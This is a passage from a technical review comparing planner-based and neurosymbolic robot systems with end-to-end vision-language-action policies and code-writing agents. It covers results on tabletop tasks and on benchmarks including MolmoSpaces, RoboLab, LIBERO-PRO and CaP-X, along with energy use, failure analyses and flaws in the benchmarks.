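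In the shortest solution, the first block goes to the right if the tower has three blocks and to the middle if it has four. With four blocks, both copies of π0 still tended to carry it to the right. The first copy had never seen a four-block game and had not been told the rules, so it had little basis for choosing the middle. The second copy's error is more revealing because it had been told to put the block in the middle. It completed this step only when it accidentally dropped the block there on its way to the right.

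The hybrid's planner treats the fourth block as one more object and searches for a longer sequence of moves. The hybrid scored 78%, a little below the predicted 86%, but the difference could easily be chance in 50 games. Because the hybrid worked out a new sequence while π0 repeated an old one, the four-block test provides evidence about reasoning that the three-block test does not.

Still, the puzzle favours symbolic planning, and the only complete games in π0's training data used three blocks, so the data did not show that the first move depends on the number of blocks. A policy trained on towers of several heights might have learned this, and trying it on a height that was not in its training data would be a fairer test of end-to-end learning.

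### The energy bill

Fine-tuning the first copy of π0 took over 40 hours on one graphics card and used 68.5 megajoules (MJ), or about 19 kilowatt-hours. Training the hybrid took 34 minutes and used 0.85 MJ, about an eightieth of the energy. Duggan and colleagues present this as a major advantage, and they expect much of it to remain even if the performance gap closes.

Nineteen kilowatt-hours is a small amount of energy to use once. The figure excludes the energy used to pretrain π0, which would widen the gap, but pretraining happens once and serves every task the model later learns. A fair comparison for a general-purpose robot would measure the energy needed to learn a hundred different tasks, along with the human time spent labelling demonstrations for the hybrid.

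The energy used during operation may matter more for a robot with a battery. π0's computer drew 115 watts during the game because it needed a graphics processor, while the hybrid's drew 19 watts without one. Computing for a three-block game used 7.96 kilojoules with π0 and 0.83 kilojoules with the hybrid. These figures exclude the arm's motors because the arm was simulated.

### TiPToP against π0.5-DROID

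The comparison by Shen and colleagues is closer to everyday work. It covers 28 scenes and 165 trials, and both systems received the same instruction and starting arrangement. π0.5-DROID had been fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations on this type of robot, and TiPToP had no robot training data at all. The designers sorted the scenes into four categories:

| Category | Example | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
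| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Put the marker in the tray | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractor | Put the cashews on the plate, with packets of figs nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Semantic | Put the toy on the plate of a similar colour | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step | Pack the coffee pods onto the tray | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

π0.5-DROID was slightly better at simple jobs, and TiPToP led by a wide margin on everything else. TiPToP was also at least as fast in all six scenes where the team compared times. In the easiest crackers scene, it averaged 15 seconds when it succeeded, including 7 seconds of perception and planning, while π0.5-DROID averaged 32 seconds. The planner computes one efficient path and follows it, whereas the VLA often hovered over an object and tried the grasp again.

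TiPToP's designers ran eight of the scenes on their own robot. A University of Pennsylvania team that had not helped develop the system ran 15 on its own robot. The other five were simulated.

| Setting | Scenes | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designers' robot | 8 | 28 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Simulation | 5 | 28 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| External team's robot | 15 | 42 of 75 | 27 of 75 |

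TiPToP's lead falls from 48 percentage points on the designers' robot to 20 on the external team's. This doesn't imply unfairness, since people who build a system tend to think of tasks that show what it is for, and they know how to set it up. The external result is the better guide, although the external team, from Pennsylvania, co-wrote the paper. TiPToP did better in 10 of that team's 15 scenes, worse in four, and tied in the cashew scene, where both systems failed all five times.

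### How much of the lead comes from planning?

The external team's scenes include all eight semantic ones, where TiPToP succeeded 26 times and π0.5-DROID 10 times. In the team's other seven scenes, TiPToP succeeded in 16 of 35 trials and π0.5-DROID in 17. TiPToP's whole advantage on the external robot therefore comes from the semantic tasks.

Most of those tasks need only one pick and one place. The hard part is working out which toy is the largest or which cup an arrow points to. TiPToP uses its vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, for this, and the symbolic planner then has very little to plan. Symbols do help, because they pass Gemini's output to the rest of the system in a form the robot will act on. But Shen and colleagues could have given π0.5-DROID similar help by having Gemini rewrite the instruction as "put the green toy on the teal plate". Without that comparison, the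 semantic results mostly show the value of a strong vision-language model.

The multi-step tasks are better evidence for planning. In simulation, TiPToP put three cubes into a bowl in 9 of 10 trials, and π0.5-DROID never did. On the designers' five multi-step scenes, TiPToP succeeded in 13 of 25 trials and π0.5-DROID in 3. A favourable choice of scenes probably cannot explain such large margins. However, the external team ran only one multi-step scene, in which the robot had to put AirPods into a cup, and π0.5-DROID succeeded three times to TiPToP's one.

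TiPToP's most distinctive ability is moving an obstacle that the instruction does not mention. The designers set up two of their multi-step scenes with an obstruction, and TiPToP succeeded in 5 of 10 trials on them, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in 2. When packing coffee pods onto an obstructed tray, one of the two tasks, TiPToP finished once and π0.5-DROID never did, but both got about two-thirds of the way on average. Ten trials are too few to show how large TiPToP's advantage is on such tasks.

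π0.5-DROID's best scenes are informative too. It put a banana in a bin in 9 of 10 simulated trials, while TiPToP, with its convex hulls, failed every time. With two red cubes to put on a plate, π0.5-DROID succeeded in all five trials and TiPToP in one. A slipped grasp ended TiPToP's attempt, and π0.5-DROID could simply try again.

### Why TiPToP failed

To find out what limits TiPToP, its designers ran another 173 trials on their own robot, using random sets of objects in random positions. The robot succeeded in 118 of them. The designers used logs and visualisations to trace each of the 55 failures to a part of the system:

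| Part | Failures | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasping | 31 | The gripper missed the object or lost its hold |
| Object shapes | 13 | The model of an object was too big or too small, which led to collisions |
| Vision-language model | 6 | Gemini missed an object or drew its box in the wrong place |
| Planner | 5 | The planner found no workable plan in time |

50 of the 55 failures came from outside the planner. If every failed grasp had succeeded on a second attempt, the success rate would have risen from 68% to 86%. The real gain would be smaller, since some second attempts would fail too. The robot could not retry because this version is open-loop, which neurosymbolic robots don't have to be.

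This breakdown is an argument for modular systems. Engineers can see from it that better grasping would help far more than a better planner, and they can replace the grasping network without changing the rest of the system.

A smaller comparison found a similar trade-off between precision and recovery. In a master's thesis, *Evaluating Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotic Manipulation*, Kemple (2025) had a scripted system and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, each move a block onto a marked dot ten times on the same arm. The scripted system succeeded ten times and OpenVLA nine. On average, the scripted system placed the block about 3 millimetres from the dot in 14 seconds, while OpenVLA placed it 54 millimetres away in 64 seconds.

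Kemple's scripted system located the block only once, before moving, and had to be recalibrated whenever someone bumped the camera or the robot's base. OpenVLA, which was not fine-tuned for the task, recovered from a bad grasp in one trial but in another kept opening and closing the gripper without getting hold of the block. The scripted system had no predicates or symbolic planner, so its precision is evidence for conventional engineering, not for symbols in particular.

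### A larger benchmark

With five or ten trials per scene, the results depend a lot on chance. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a set of simulated environments from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, allows much larger tests. It contains over 230,000 indoor scenes and 48,000 objects that a robot can handle. TiPToP's designers used it to test their system on nine kinds of pick-and-place task, with 1,000 attempts at each.

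Here are the scores in Shen and colleagues' paper, together with those for one of the nine tasks, placing an object next to another:

| System | Type | All nine tasks | Placing next to an object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MolmoBot (best version) | VLA with in-distribution training | 60.1% | 28.7% |
| TiPToP | Planner with pretrained networks | 46.1% | 38.0% |
| WALL-OSS-0.5 | VLA | 41.3% | 15.9% |
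| Cosmos3-Nano | WAM | 37.8% | 22.9% |
| Psi-R2 | WAM | 27.6% | 2.9% |
| MolmoAct2-DROID | VLA | 24.7% | 18.5% |
| π0.5-DROID | VLA | 13.6% | 10.3% |

MolmoBot, also from the Allen Institute, was trained in-distribution, meaning on data from the same simulator as the test, while TiPToP had no such data. MolmoBot, a VLA, beat TiPToP, a planner, by 14 points, and whether that lead is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. TiPToP's first place among the systems other than MolmoBot is the relevant result for judging how a robot copes with a setting for which nobody has collected data. But developers can generate as much simulated data as they like, so MolmoBot's lead is relevant to deciding which approach gives the best robot.

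TiPToP also had help from the simulator, which gave it exact depths in this benchmark so that it didn't have to estimate them. But it used only the wrist camera, while the other systems had several views. *MolmoSpaces* reports a correlation of 0.96 between policies' performance in its simulations and on real robots. That correlation may not hold for a planner given exact depths, since errors about shape caused 13 of the 55 failures on the real robot.

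The choice of VLA matters even more. π0.5-DROID, the VLA in the tabletop trials, comes last in this table, and WALL-OSS-0.5 scores three times as high. The score of 98 to 55 is therefore weak evidence of how TiPToP would do against the best VLAs of mid-2026. π0.5-DROID's low score may also come partly from the benchmark's setup, since *MolmoSpaces* found that policies are sensitive to the wording of the instruction, the arm's initial position and anything blocking the camera. On the two real robots, π0.5-DROID succeeded in 31% of trials.

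Among systems without in-distribution training, TiPToP came first on five of the nine tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute this to complicated instructions and constraints, which are difficult for end-to-end policies. But three of the five tasks are variants of picking up a single object, and Cosmos3-Nano did better on the task that requires identifying objects by colour. Exact depth data could explain part of TiPToP's success at picking up objects.

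All nine tasks involve only picking up objects and, in some cases, placing them somewhere. The designers left out the benchmark's opening and closing tasks because TiPToP has no skill for them. That is reasonable in a test of planning, but a household robot that could not open a cupboard would fail at many jobs however well it planned.

### How long the lead lasted

Kumar (2026) announced in *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search*, posted on 8 May, that TiPToP had scored 46.1%, nearly double the next-best result among systems that had not trained on MolmoBot's data. The paper's table, which cites a web page the team looked up in July, lists WALL-OSS-0.5 at 41.3% and TiPToP still at 46.1%. TiPToP's lead had shrunk to less than five points in a few months.

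A trend like this would undermine the claim that hybrids will remain competitive. But a few months of results on one benchmark are weak evidence of such a trend, especially when the benchmark is new and developers can still make easy gains on it, and hybrids can also improve.

A further fine-tuned version of MolmoBot may also rival TiPToP's best result, which was on placing one object next to another. *Atomic Policy* (2026) reports that this version scored 43.5% on that task, and 48.5% when a vision-language model also planned the phases of the task and checked the result. The scoring may differ from that in TiPToP's table, and the fine-tuned versions were tested on only 20 episodes, so a single episode changes the score by five percentage points.

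The system in *Atomic Policy* is modular but not neurosymbolic, because both its planner and its controller are neural networks. MolmoBot's score fell to 27.5% when it was trained to use points marking the relevant places but had no planning or checking. The extra guidance made the learned policy worse until the rest of the system could use it, much as π0 had trouble with correct plans.

A second leaderboard, which NVIDIA maintains for the 120-task RoboLab benchmark, includes both kinds of robot. Two entries combine task and motion planning with pretrained networks, and they score 42.3% and 34.4%. Both beat π0.5, the model that TiPToP used as its baseline, which scores 28.0%. Newer end-to-end policies score higher than either planner, with the best VLA at 49.2% and the best world action model at 46.2%. The better planner's networks have about 350 million weights, compared with 8 billion in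 the best VLA, but both planners also receive depth readings, which the VLA does not.

If explicit planning helps most with long tasks, the planners' scores should fall less than the VLAs' as tasks get harder. The RoboLab results support this only weakly. The better planner drops from 46.6% on simple tasks to 31.8% on complex ones, less than the best VLA, which drops from 51.6% to 32.4%. But the weaker planner loses nearly half its score, falling from 42.8% to 22.9%, while the best world action model falls only from 46.9% to 40.0%.

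AMP1 ranks first on RoboLab, scoring 86.0% overall and 79.1% on complex tasks, far ahead of every planner and every VLA. NVIDIA classes it as an "Agentic LM", which usually means that a language model directs the robot by calling other programs. If that is true of AMP1, it is closer to code-as-policy than to either of the designs compared on the Hanoi and cracker tasks.

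## Which tasks favour end-to-end learning, and which expose its limits?

Most of the blocks, cubes and packets in those comparisons were rigid, and all stayed still until the robot touched them. Planners do best with such objects, because standard task and motion planning assumes rigid bodies with known shapes. Learned policies have their clearest advantage where this assumption fails.

### What planners rarely attempt

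To plan a movement for a can, a program needs the can's shape and six numbers for its position and orientation. For a towel, it would need the position of every fold, including the hidden ones, and a prediction of how each fold will move when the gripper pulls a corner. Cables and liquids raise the same problem, which a VLA avoids because it doesn't need any such description.

The boundary is less clear for tight insertion, which people often count among the skills that robots must learn. For *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), seven of the researchers wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, including inserting a peg, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. The programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. But the researchers were experienced roboticists who debugged each program until it worked, and learned policies are meant to make that labour unnecessary.

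*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for learned dexterity in RLDX-1, a VLA from the company RLWRLD and the Korean university KAIST. In the developers' own tests on ALLEX, a humanoid with 48 degrees of freedom, RLDX-1 succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with around 40% for π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6.

Much of RLDX-1's lead came from abilities that the other two models lack. It caught objects on a moving conveyor belt in over 87.5% of attempts, and π0.5 did so in less than 29.2%. A single image doesn't show which way an object is moving, so RLDX-1 takes in four successive frames and compares each small region with its neighbours in space and time. In another task, the robot had to choose a box based on something seen earlier. RLDX-1, which stores summaries of three past moments, succeeded 91.7% of the time, while the other two models had success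 rates in the 30s. RLDX-1 also uses torque readings from the robot's joints, because camera images often don't show how hard a hand is pressing.

RLDX-1 had trained on the company's own recordings of ALLEX, so its lead may reflect its data as well as its design. Even with a success rate of 86.8%, it failed once in every seven or eight attempts, which is too often for a robot working unattended. Its lead was also smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On a different humanoid, it succeeded 54.2% of the time with objects it had not trained on, compared with 37.5% for π0.5. On unfamiliar tasks, RLDX-1 succeeded 54.2% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 45.8% of the time.

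Recovery from slips depends on training as well as on fresh camera images, because a policy trained only on smooth demonstrations has no example of what to do after a fumble. To address this, Kim and colleagues ran the trained policy, noted where it failed, recorded more demonstrations of those situations and repeated the process. For the hardest tasks, they could add reinforcement learning, in which a second network, the critic, estimates how well an attempt is going. The estimate falls when the robot fumbles a cube and rises again after a successful retry, and these changes help the policy learn which movements to prefer. A planner that looked again after each action could also recover from a dropped can, but it would have more trouble with a packet still sliding through the fingers.

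### A nearly solved benchmark

The limits of VLAs are easiest to see on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that most VLA developers use. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, contain ten tasks each. Developers train on 50 human demonstrations per task and usually test each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts across the four suites.

VLAs now fail very few of these. In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) took an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining and trained it on LIBERO to write its movements as whole numbers in plain text. It scored 94.7%, and the best model in their comparison scored 97.1%. By late 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 98.2% for a world action model and put the best published result at 98.6%. That difference is eight episodes out of 2,000, so LIBERO can no longer rank the best models.

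LIBERO is also easy to pass by memory. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted very slightly. *ManipScope* (2026) reports that an object's starting point varies within a square of 5 by 5 centimetres in the Object suite, and mostly 2 by 2 in Spatial and Goal. Across all ten Object tasks, the target stands in one of only two places. A policy can therefore learn to associate "salad dressing" with a place on the table instead of with the object.

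### Moving the objects and changing the request

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to find out whether policies had done this. It changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. For example, the original instruction might be to put the moka pot on the stove. In the position test, the moka pot and the frying pan swap places. In the task test, the frying pan replaces the moka pot in the instruction.

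On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the early VLAs OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to zero or almost zero, both when objects swapped places and when the task was new. π0.5 scored 8% to 38% with swapped objects, depending on the suite, but 1% or less on new tasks. Changing the look of the objects or rewording the instruction hardly affected π0.5, which averaged about 96% in each of those tests.

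Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested a wider range of changes in a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. These are some of their success rates:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Camera moved | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Objects moved or added | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |
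| Instruction reworded | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |
| New background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |

Changing the camera position or the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. Adding a wrist camera helped a great deal with changes in camera position. With the room camera alone, OpenVLA-OFT scored only 16.8% when that camera was moved.

Explicit geometry helps a robot handle a change only if its model is updated to reflect that change. An unusual starting pose is an ordinary problem for a planner, which computes a path from wherever the arm is. But a planner that uses a fixed room camera would fail if someone moved the camera without recalibrating it.

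### The wrong instruction

The leaderboard scores of 1% or less on new tasks are probably too low. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) found that the benchmark's software takes each instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. So with the usual test programs, the robot is told, for example, to move the moka pot and then marked down for not moving the frying pan. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which leaderboard entries this affected.

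Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, corrected the fault and ran the official π0.5 model again:

| Suite | Objects swapped, leaderboard | Objects swapped, corrected run | New task, leaderboard | New task, corrected run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 20% | 46.6% | 1% | 53.0% |
| Object | 17% | 18.2% | 1% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 38% | 34.2% | 0% | 21.2% |
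| Long | 8% | 9.4% | 1% | 17.0% |
| Average | 21% | 27% | 1% | 26% |

Singh and Kanjilal cite another re-test, posted in an online issue thread, which also gave an average of 26% on new tasks. The two results agree to within about a percentage point on every suite, which is good evidence that the old figure was an artefact. The higher score for swapped objects in the Spatial suite must have another cause, because swapping objects doesn't change the instruction.

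The often-repeated figure of about 1% also appears in Fu and colleagues' paper. Their π0.5 scores are 17% to 38% with swapped objects and 0% to 1% on new tasks. These scores match the leaderboard exactly for the three suites they cover, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Even after the correction, a model that is nearly perfect on LIBERO fails about three-quarters of the time when the correct movement changes.

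### How a policy passes without looking for the object

Zhou and colleagues argue that the policies memorise movements and layouts. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and left nothing in its place, it grasped at the empty space. It also carried out the usual movement when the instruction was a random string of letters. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with a normal one, and they concluded that VLAs tend to ignore language.

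Chen and colleagues' later experiments suggest that this conclusion is too simple. They gave π0.5 altered tasks and classified what it did in 381 attempts. It followed a familiar but mostly wrong behavior in 69%, did what the task required, or nearly so, in 27%, and made no coherent movement in only 4%. The familiar behavior sometimes came from a different training task, which would not be expected of a policy that ignored its instructions.

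The policy did use vision. In nine attempts, the team swapped the target with another object and also moved that other object a short distance. The robot followed the wrong object to its new position every time. Chen and colleagues call this pattern instruction-action binding. The instruction selects a familiar movement, and vision then adjusts the movement to whatever object is in roughly the expected place.

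While the robot worked on one task, they also repeatedly took the internal network state that its action expert reads and replaced it with one computed for another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement state also contained an old view of the scene.

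The training objective explains why a policy might learn this way. With the flow-matching loss used to train the π0 models, the ideal network outputs the average correct direction for its inputs:

v\*(*X*_τ, τ, *o*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *L*) = E[ *A*ₜ − ε | *X*_τ, τ, *o*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *L* ]

Here *X*_τ is the blend of noise ε and the demonstrated chunk *A*ₜ, as before. If every demonstration of the instruction *L* follows nearly the same path, the average hardly depends on where the images *o*ₜ show the moka pot. A network that uses *L* to look up a stored path then has almost the same loss as one that finds the pot first, so training does little to make the network find the pot.

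More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. When Chen and colleagues increased the LIBERO training data from a quarter of the demonstrations to all of them, success with swapped objects and new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar tasks.

### Does more varied training close the gap?

If narrow data cause the problem, demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements should reduce it. Chen and colleagues made such demonstrations by mirroring and sometimes shifting LIBERO scenes, then replaying the transformed movements in the simulator. They kept the successful replays and trained the network on each one together with its original. Without any change to the network's architecture, average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% on new tasks.

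The variety has to be visible to the robot. In an early version for the Object suite, the team mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the policy could not tell which of two movements the scene required. Variety also helps only with the distinctions it covers. The Spatial instructions always mention a bowl, and the improved policy still picked up the bowl when told to move something else.

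The method also worked on a physical UR5e arm. When trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When the 400 demonstrations were spread across four layouts, it succeeded in 30, or 35 with paired training. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that varied data help more than repetitions. It is also encouraging for end-to-end learning, since the team needed neither a planner nor a larger data set.

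Another approach is to give the policy an explicit description of the scene. Singh and Kanjilal, of the company ragento.ai, trained a detector that lists each object with its position and angle, and a small network that turns this list and other inputs into movement. Their model has 0.21 billion weights, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5, but it succeeded in about 59% of attempts with swapped objects and 52% on new tasks, roughly twice π0.5's corrected scores. To check that the list mattered, they shuffled the positions in it without changing the camera images. Success in the Object suite's original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

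RageVLA is modular but not neurosymbolic, because no program applies rules to its list of objects. The company also trained it on over 130,000 generated demonstrations with widely varied layouts, and did not test the list and the data separately. The detector learned from labels supplied by the simulator and recognises only LIBERO's objects.

*Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) isolates the effect of explicit information better, because it compares models trained on the same data with and without that information. Giving π0.5's action-producing layers a 3D point that marks the relevant place raised its score from 47.0% to 72.2% when positions changed, and from 37.3% to 75.9% when the task changed. The result supports using explicit intermediate information, though a 3D point is much simpler than a set of predicates and operators.

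Newer models have closed some gaps more than others. On LIBERO-Plus, Kim and colleagues report 54.6% for π0, 86.5% for π0.5 and 86.7% for RLDX-1, and *ΔWAM* reports 87.8%. On the test that starts the arm in a different pose, π0 scored 6.6% and *ΔWAM*'s model scored 96.2%.

Progress on LIBERO-PRO is less even. The VLA in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) scores 93% with reworded instructions but only 18% with changed positions and 21% on changed tasks. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45% across changed positions and tasks, against 11% for π0.5. The π0.5 figure includes the doubtful scores on new tasks, so the corrected average of about 26% is a fairer baseline. Newer VLAs remain weak on these two tests, which require a different basic movement, whereas most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus leave the movement intact.

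All these policies had trained on a narrow set of tasks just before the test. The results therefore describe a general VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and may understate what the same model could do after broader training.

### Longer household tasks

Success also falls steeply when a job has many steps. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, separates single actions from composite tasks. Kim and colleagues report these results:

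| | Single actions | Composite tasks seen in training | New composite tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 61.1% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| RLDX-1 | 67.3% | 19.0% | 5.6% |

As with the Towers of Hanoi, failures on individual actions could produce much of the decline, so the decline alone doesn't show that VLAs can't plan. At a success rate of 67.3% per action, a robot would complete four actions in a row only 21% of the time and seven in a row 6% of the time. The drop from familiar to new composite tasks is better evidence that VLAs struggle to combine skills, provided that the new tasks are not simply longer.

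CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, gives the robot five instructions one after another, removing the need for planning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, π0.5 completed the first task 89.2% of the time and all five 57.6% of the time. If failures were independent, the expected five-task success rate would be 0.892⁵, or 56%. Training on matched pairs of existing demonstrations raised first-task success to 95.2% and five-task success to 75.6%.

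*RoboCerebra*, by Han, Qiu and colleagues, focuses on testing planning and memory. Its simulated chores average 9.1 steps, with some exceeding 20, and the recordings are about six times as long as those in earlier benchmarks. In some chores, the robot must remember which part of a cabinet it has already searched. In others, an object moves during the task, so the plan no longer fits the scene. The same OpenVLA controller performs the movements every time, while different vision-language models plan the steps, judge whether each step is complete and keep track of what has happened.

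Because the controller stays the same, differences in score can be traced to the planner. Han and colleagues compared only neural planners, so their test can't show whether a symbolic planner would do better. A symbolic planner could replace the neural one, and the chores should suit it, since the benchmark's software describes each step by where objects start and end up and checks that the sequence of steps is consistent.

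Good planning would solve only part of the problem. Fu and colleagues tested a wheeled humanoid on picking up a radio from a table in BEHAVIOR, a third household simulator. A program written by experts brought the robot within a metre of the radio in 88% of 25 trials, but the robot picked it up in only 36%. Often it had driven so close that it lost sight of the radio or couldn't find a good grasp. The robot wasn't using a VLA, so this was a failure of explicit programming.

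### Would a hybrid have scored higher?

Nearly all the entrants on these benchmarks are learned policies, so the scores mainly compare VLAs with one another, although a low VLA score is often taken as an argument for symbols. In principle, a planner like TiPToP should cope well with swapped objects because it locates every object again before each plan. It would still have to grasp a moka pot by a suitable part, and in a simulated kitchen it would also need skills that TiPToP lacks, such as operating stoves and drawers.

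An explicit program doesn't guarantee robustness either. CaP-Agent0, Fu and colleagues' agent that writes robot code, scored only 12% to 26% when objects were swapped. Its apparent lead over π0.5 on new tasks also disappeared in two of three suites when π0.5 got the right instruction.

Other agents have also been tested on LIBERO-PRO, but under different conditions. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes an agent that directs a frozen VLA. Before the scored attempts, the agent explores each changed task in one arrangement and stores what it finds, then retrieves those notes when it is scored on ten other arrangements. This would be a sensible way to introduce a robot to a new kitchen. But a VLA that first sees the changed task in a scored attempt faces a harder test, so a fair comparison would give it a practice run and some way to learn from it.

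## Can a language model supply the symbolic part itself?

A robot can also get its symbols from a programming language. A short Python program can name objects, test conditions and repeat steps. Language models have learned from a great deal of code and can write such programs, so no one has to write a PDDL domain or label demonstrations from which to learn one. This is the idea behind code-as-policy, and agents of this kind improved a lot during 2026.

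### From an instruction to a program

The model works from the instruction, a description or camera images of the scene, and a list of functions that find objects, propose grasps or move the arm. For the left packet of crackers, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
name = "left packet of peanut butter crackers"
grasp = find_grasp(segment(name))   # None if every grasp would collide
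if grasp is None:
    pick(find_grasp(segment("soda can")))
    place_at(find_free_space("table"))
    grasp = find_grasp(segment(name))
pick(grasp)
place_on(segment("left tray"))
print(distance(segment(name), segment("left tray")))
```

`segment` takes a new picture and outlines the object that the phrase describes. If the can blocks every grasp, the robot moves the can to an empty spot and looks for a grasp again. The last line measures how far the packet ended up from the tray.

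A single-turn system stops there. A multi-turn system returns the printed result to the model. If the result is 0.22, the packet is 22 centimetres from the tray and has probably slipped, so the model can write a second program that finds the packet and tries again. Execution is therefore closed-loop between programs, although the arm may still move without feedback while each program runs.

TiPToP also moves the can, because its planner tries longer plans until one satisfies the constraints. This program moves the can only because the model thought of a blocked packet when it wrote the `if` line. With two cans in the way, the program would move one, find no grasp and stop with an error. The model would then have to understand the error and write something better. A program could pass the search for a plan to a symbolic planner, but the functions that Fu and colleagues gave their agents find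 objects and compute movements, and none of them searches over operators.

### Taking away the ready-made functions

Early code-as-policy systems had functions that did much of the job, such as one for stacking objects in order. To find out how much of the success came from the model and how much from the engineers, Fu and colleagues tested 12 models in CaP-X on the seven simulated tasks that their own programs completed 88.5% of the time. Each model had 100 trials per task under each set of conditions. The four single-turn conditions were:

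| Condition | Functions | Information about the scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | Estimates from camera images |
| S3 | Low-level, with examples of their use | Estimates from camera images |
| S4 | Low-level, with descriptions only | Estimates from camera images |

A single high-level function can segment the cube, work out where the gripper should go and call a solver for the joint angles. With the low-level functions, the model has to do all of this itself. Average success fell at each step from S1 to S4, and no model matched the human programs in S4. Crashed programs account for only part of the decline.

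Much of the credit for the high scores of earlier systems therefore belongs to the people who wrote the functions. Hand-written operators raise the same problem. But ready-made functions also restrict what a program can do. With low-level functions, some models wrote programs that tried another way of finding an object when the first one failed. A fixed high-level function would not have allowed this.

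### How repeated attempts help

The models recovered much of the lost success when they could try again. Seeing printed results and error messages helped most models. Adding the new camera image directly made performance worse than text alone, perhaps because models rarely train on code together with pictures of a robot executing it. The models did best when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed since the last image. Given these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions than it had in a single turn using high-level ones.

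CaP-Agent0 combines this feedback with two other aids, without changing any model's weights. The first is a library of nine helper functions that Gemini 3 Pro extracted from successful programs by all 12 models. For the second, the system generates nine candidate programs at every turn, and another model call merges them into one.

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks while using only low-level functions. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because it could revise its program during a trial and the humans could not, and because its library came from solutions to the same seven tasks. Revising also helped in the BEHAVIOR household simulator, where CaP-Agent0 repositioned the robot to see the radio better and picked it up in 56% of trials, compared with 36% for the human program.

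It did much worse on LIBERO-PRO. On changed requests, it succeeded 14% to 18% of the time, depending on the suite, and averaged 16%. With the instruction fault corrected, π0.5 averaged 28% on the same three suites.

### Training a model to write robot programs

Fu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to improve a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 7 billion weights. They ran its programs in simulation and rewarded the ones that completed the task. During training, the functions returned exact object positions, so that a correct program would not lose its reward because of a perception error. The tests used camera images:

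| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wiping a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lifting a cube, physical robot | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stacking cubes, physical robot | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The model had not practised on the physical robot before its 25 trials per task there. Levine objects to simulation because better models learn to tell it apart from reality. That objection is weaker here because the model works with text and calls the same functions in both settings, while the segmentation network and the arm's controller handle the differences between them. However, the tasks are simple, and the model had trained on each of them.

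*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to longer exchanges. Its 4-billion-weight model has 22 functions for looking, measuring and moving, but none for grasping or placing, so the model itself must choose where to put the gripper and when to close it. Before training, the model completed none of 240 LIBERO episodes. Fine-tuning on examples generated with GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model from OpenAI, raised its success rate to 55.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 73.8%.

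An episode takes about 33 requests to the model, and success is known only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which requests deserve the credit. The team therefore trained a critic, a small set of networks that estimates the chance of success from the simulator's exact state. Leaving out some small penalties for wasted actions, the immediate credit for request *t* is

δₜ = *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *t*) − *V*(*s*ₜ, *t*)

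where *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation before the request and *V* is the critic's estimate. If the robot only takes a picture, the state hardly changes and the immediate credit is close to zero. In episodes from an earlier version of the model, a successful grasp typically raised the estimate by about 6 percentage points, while a failed one lowered it by less than 1. Requests that only look at the scene still receive some credit from the grasps they make possible. The critic has no role after training, so the robot does not need to know the exact state when it works.

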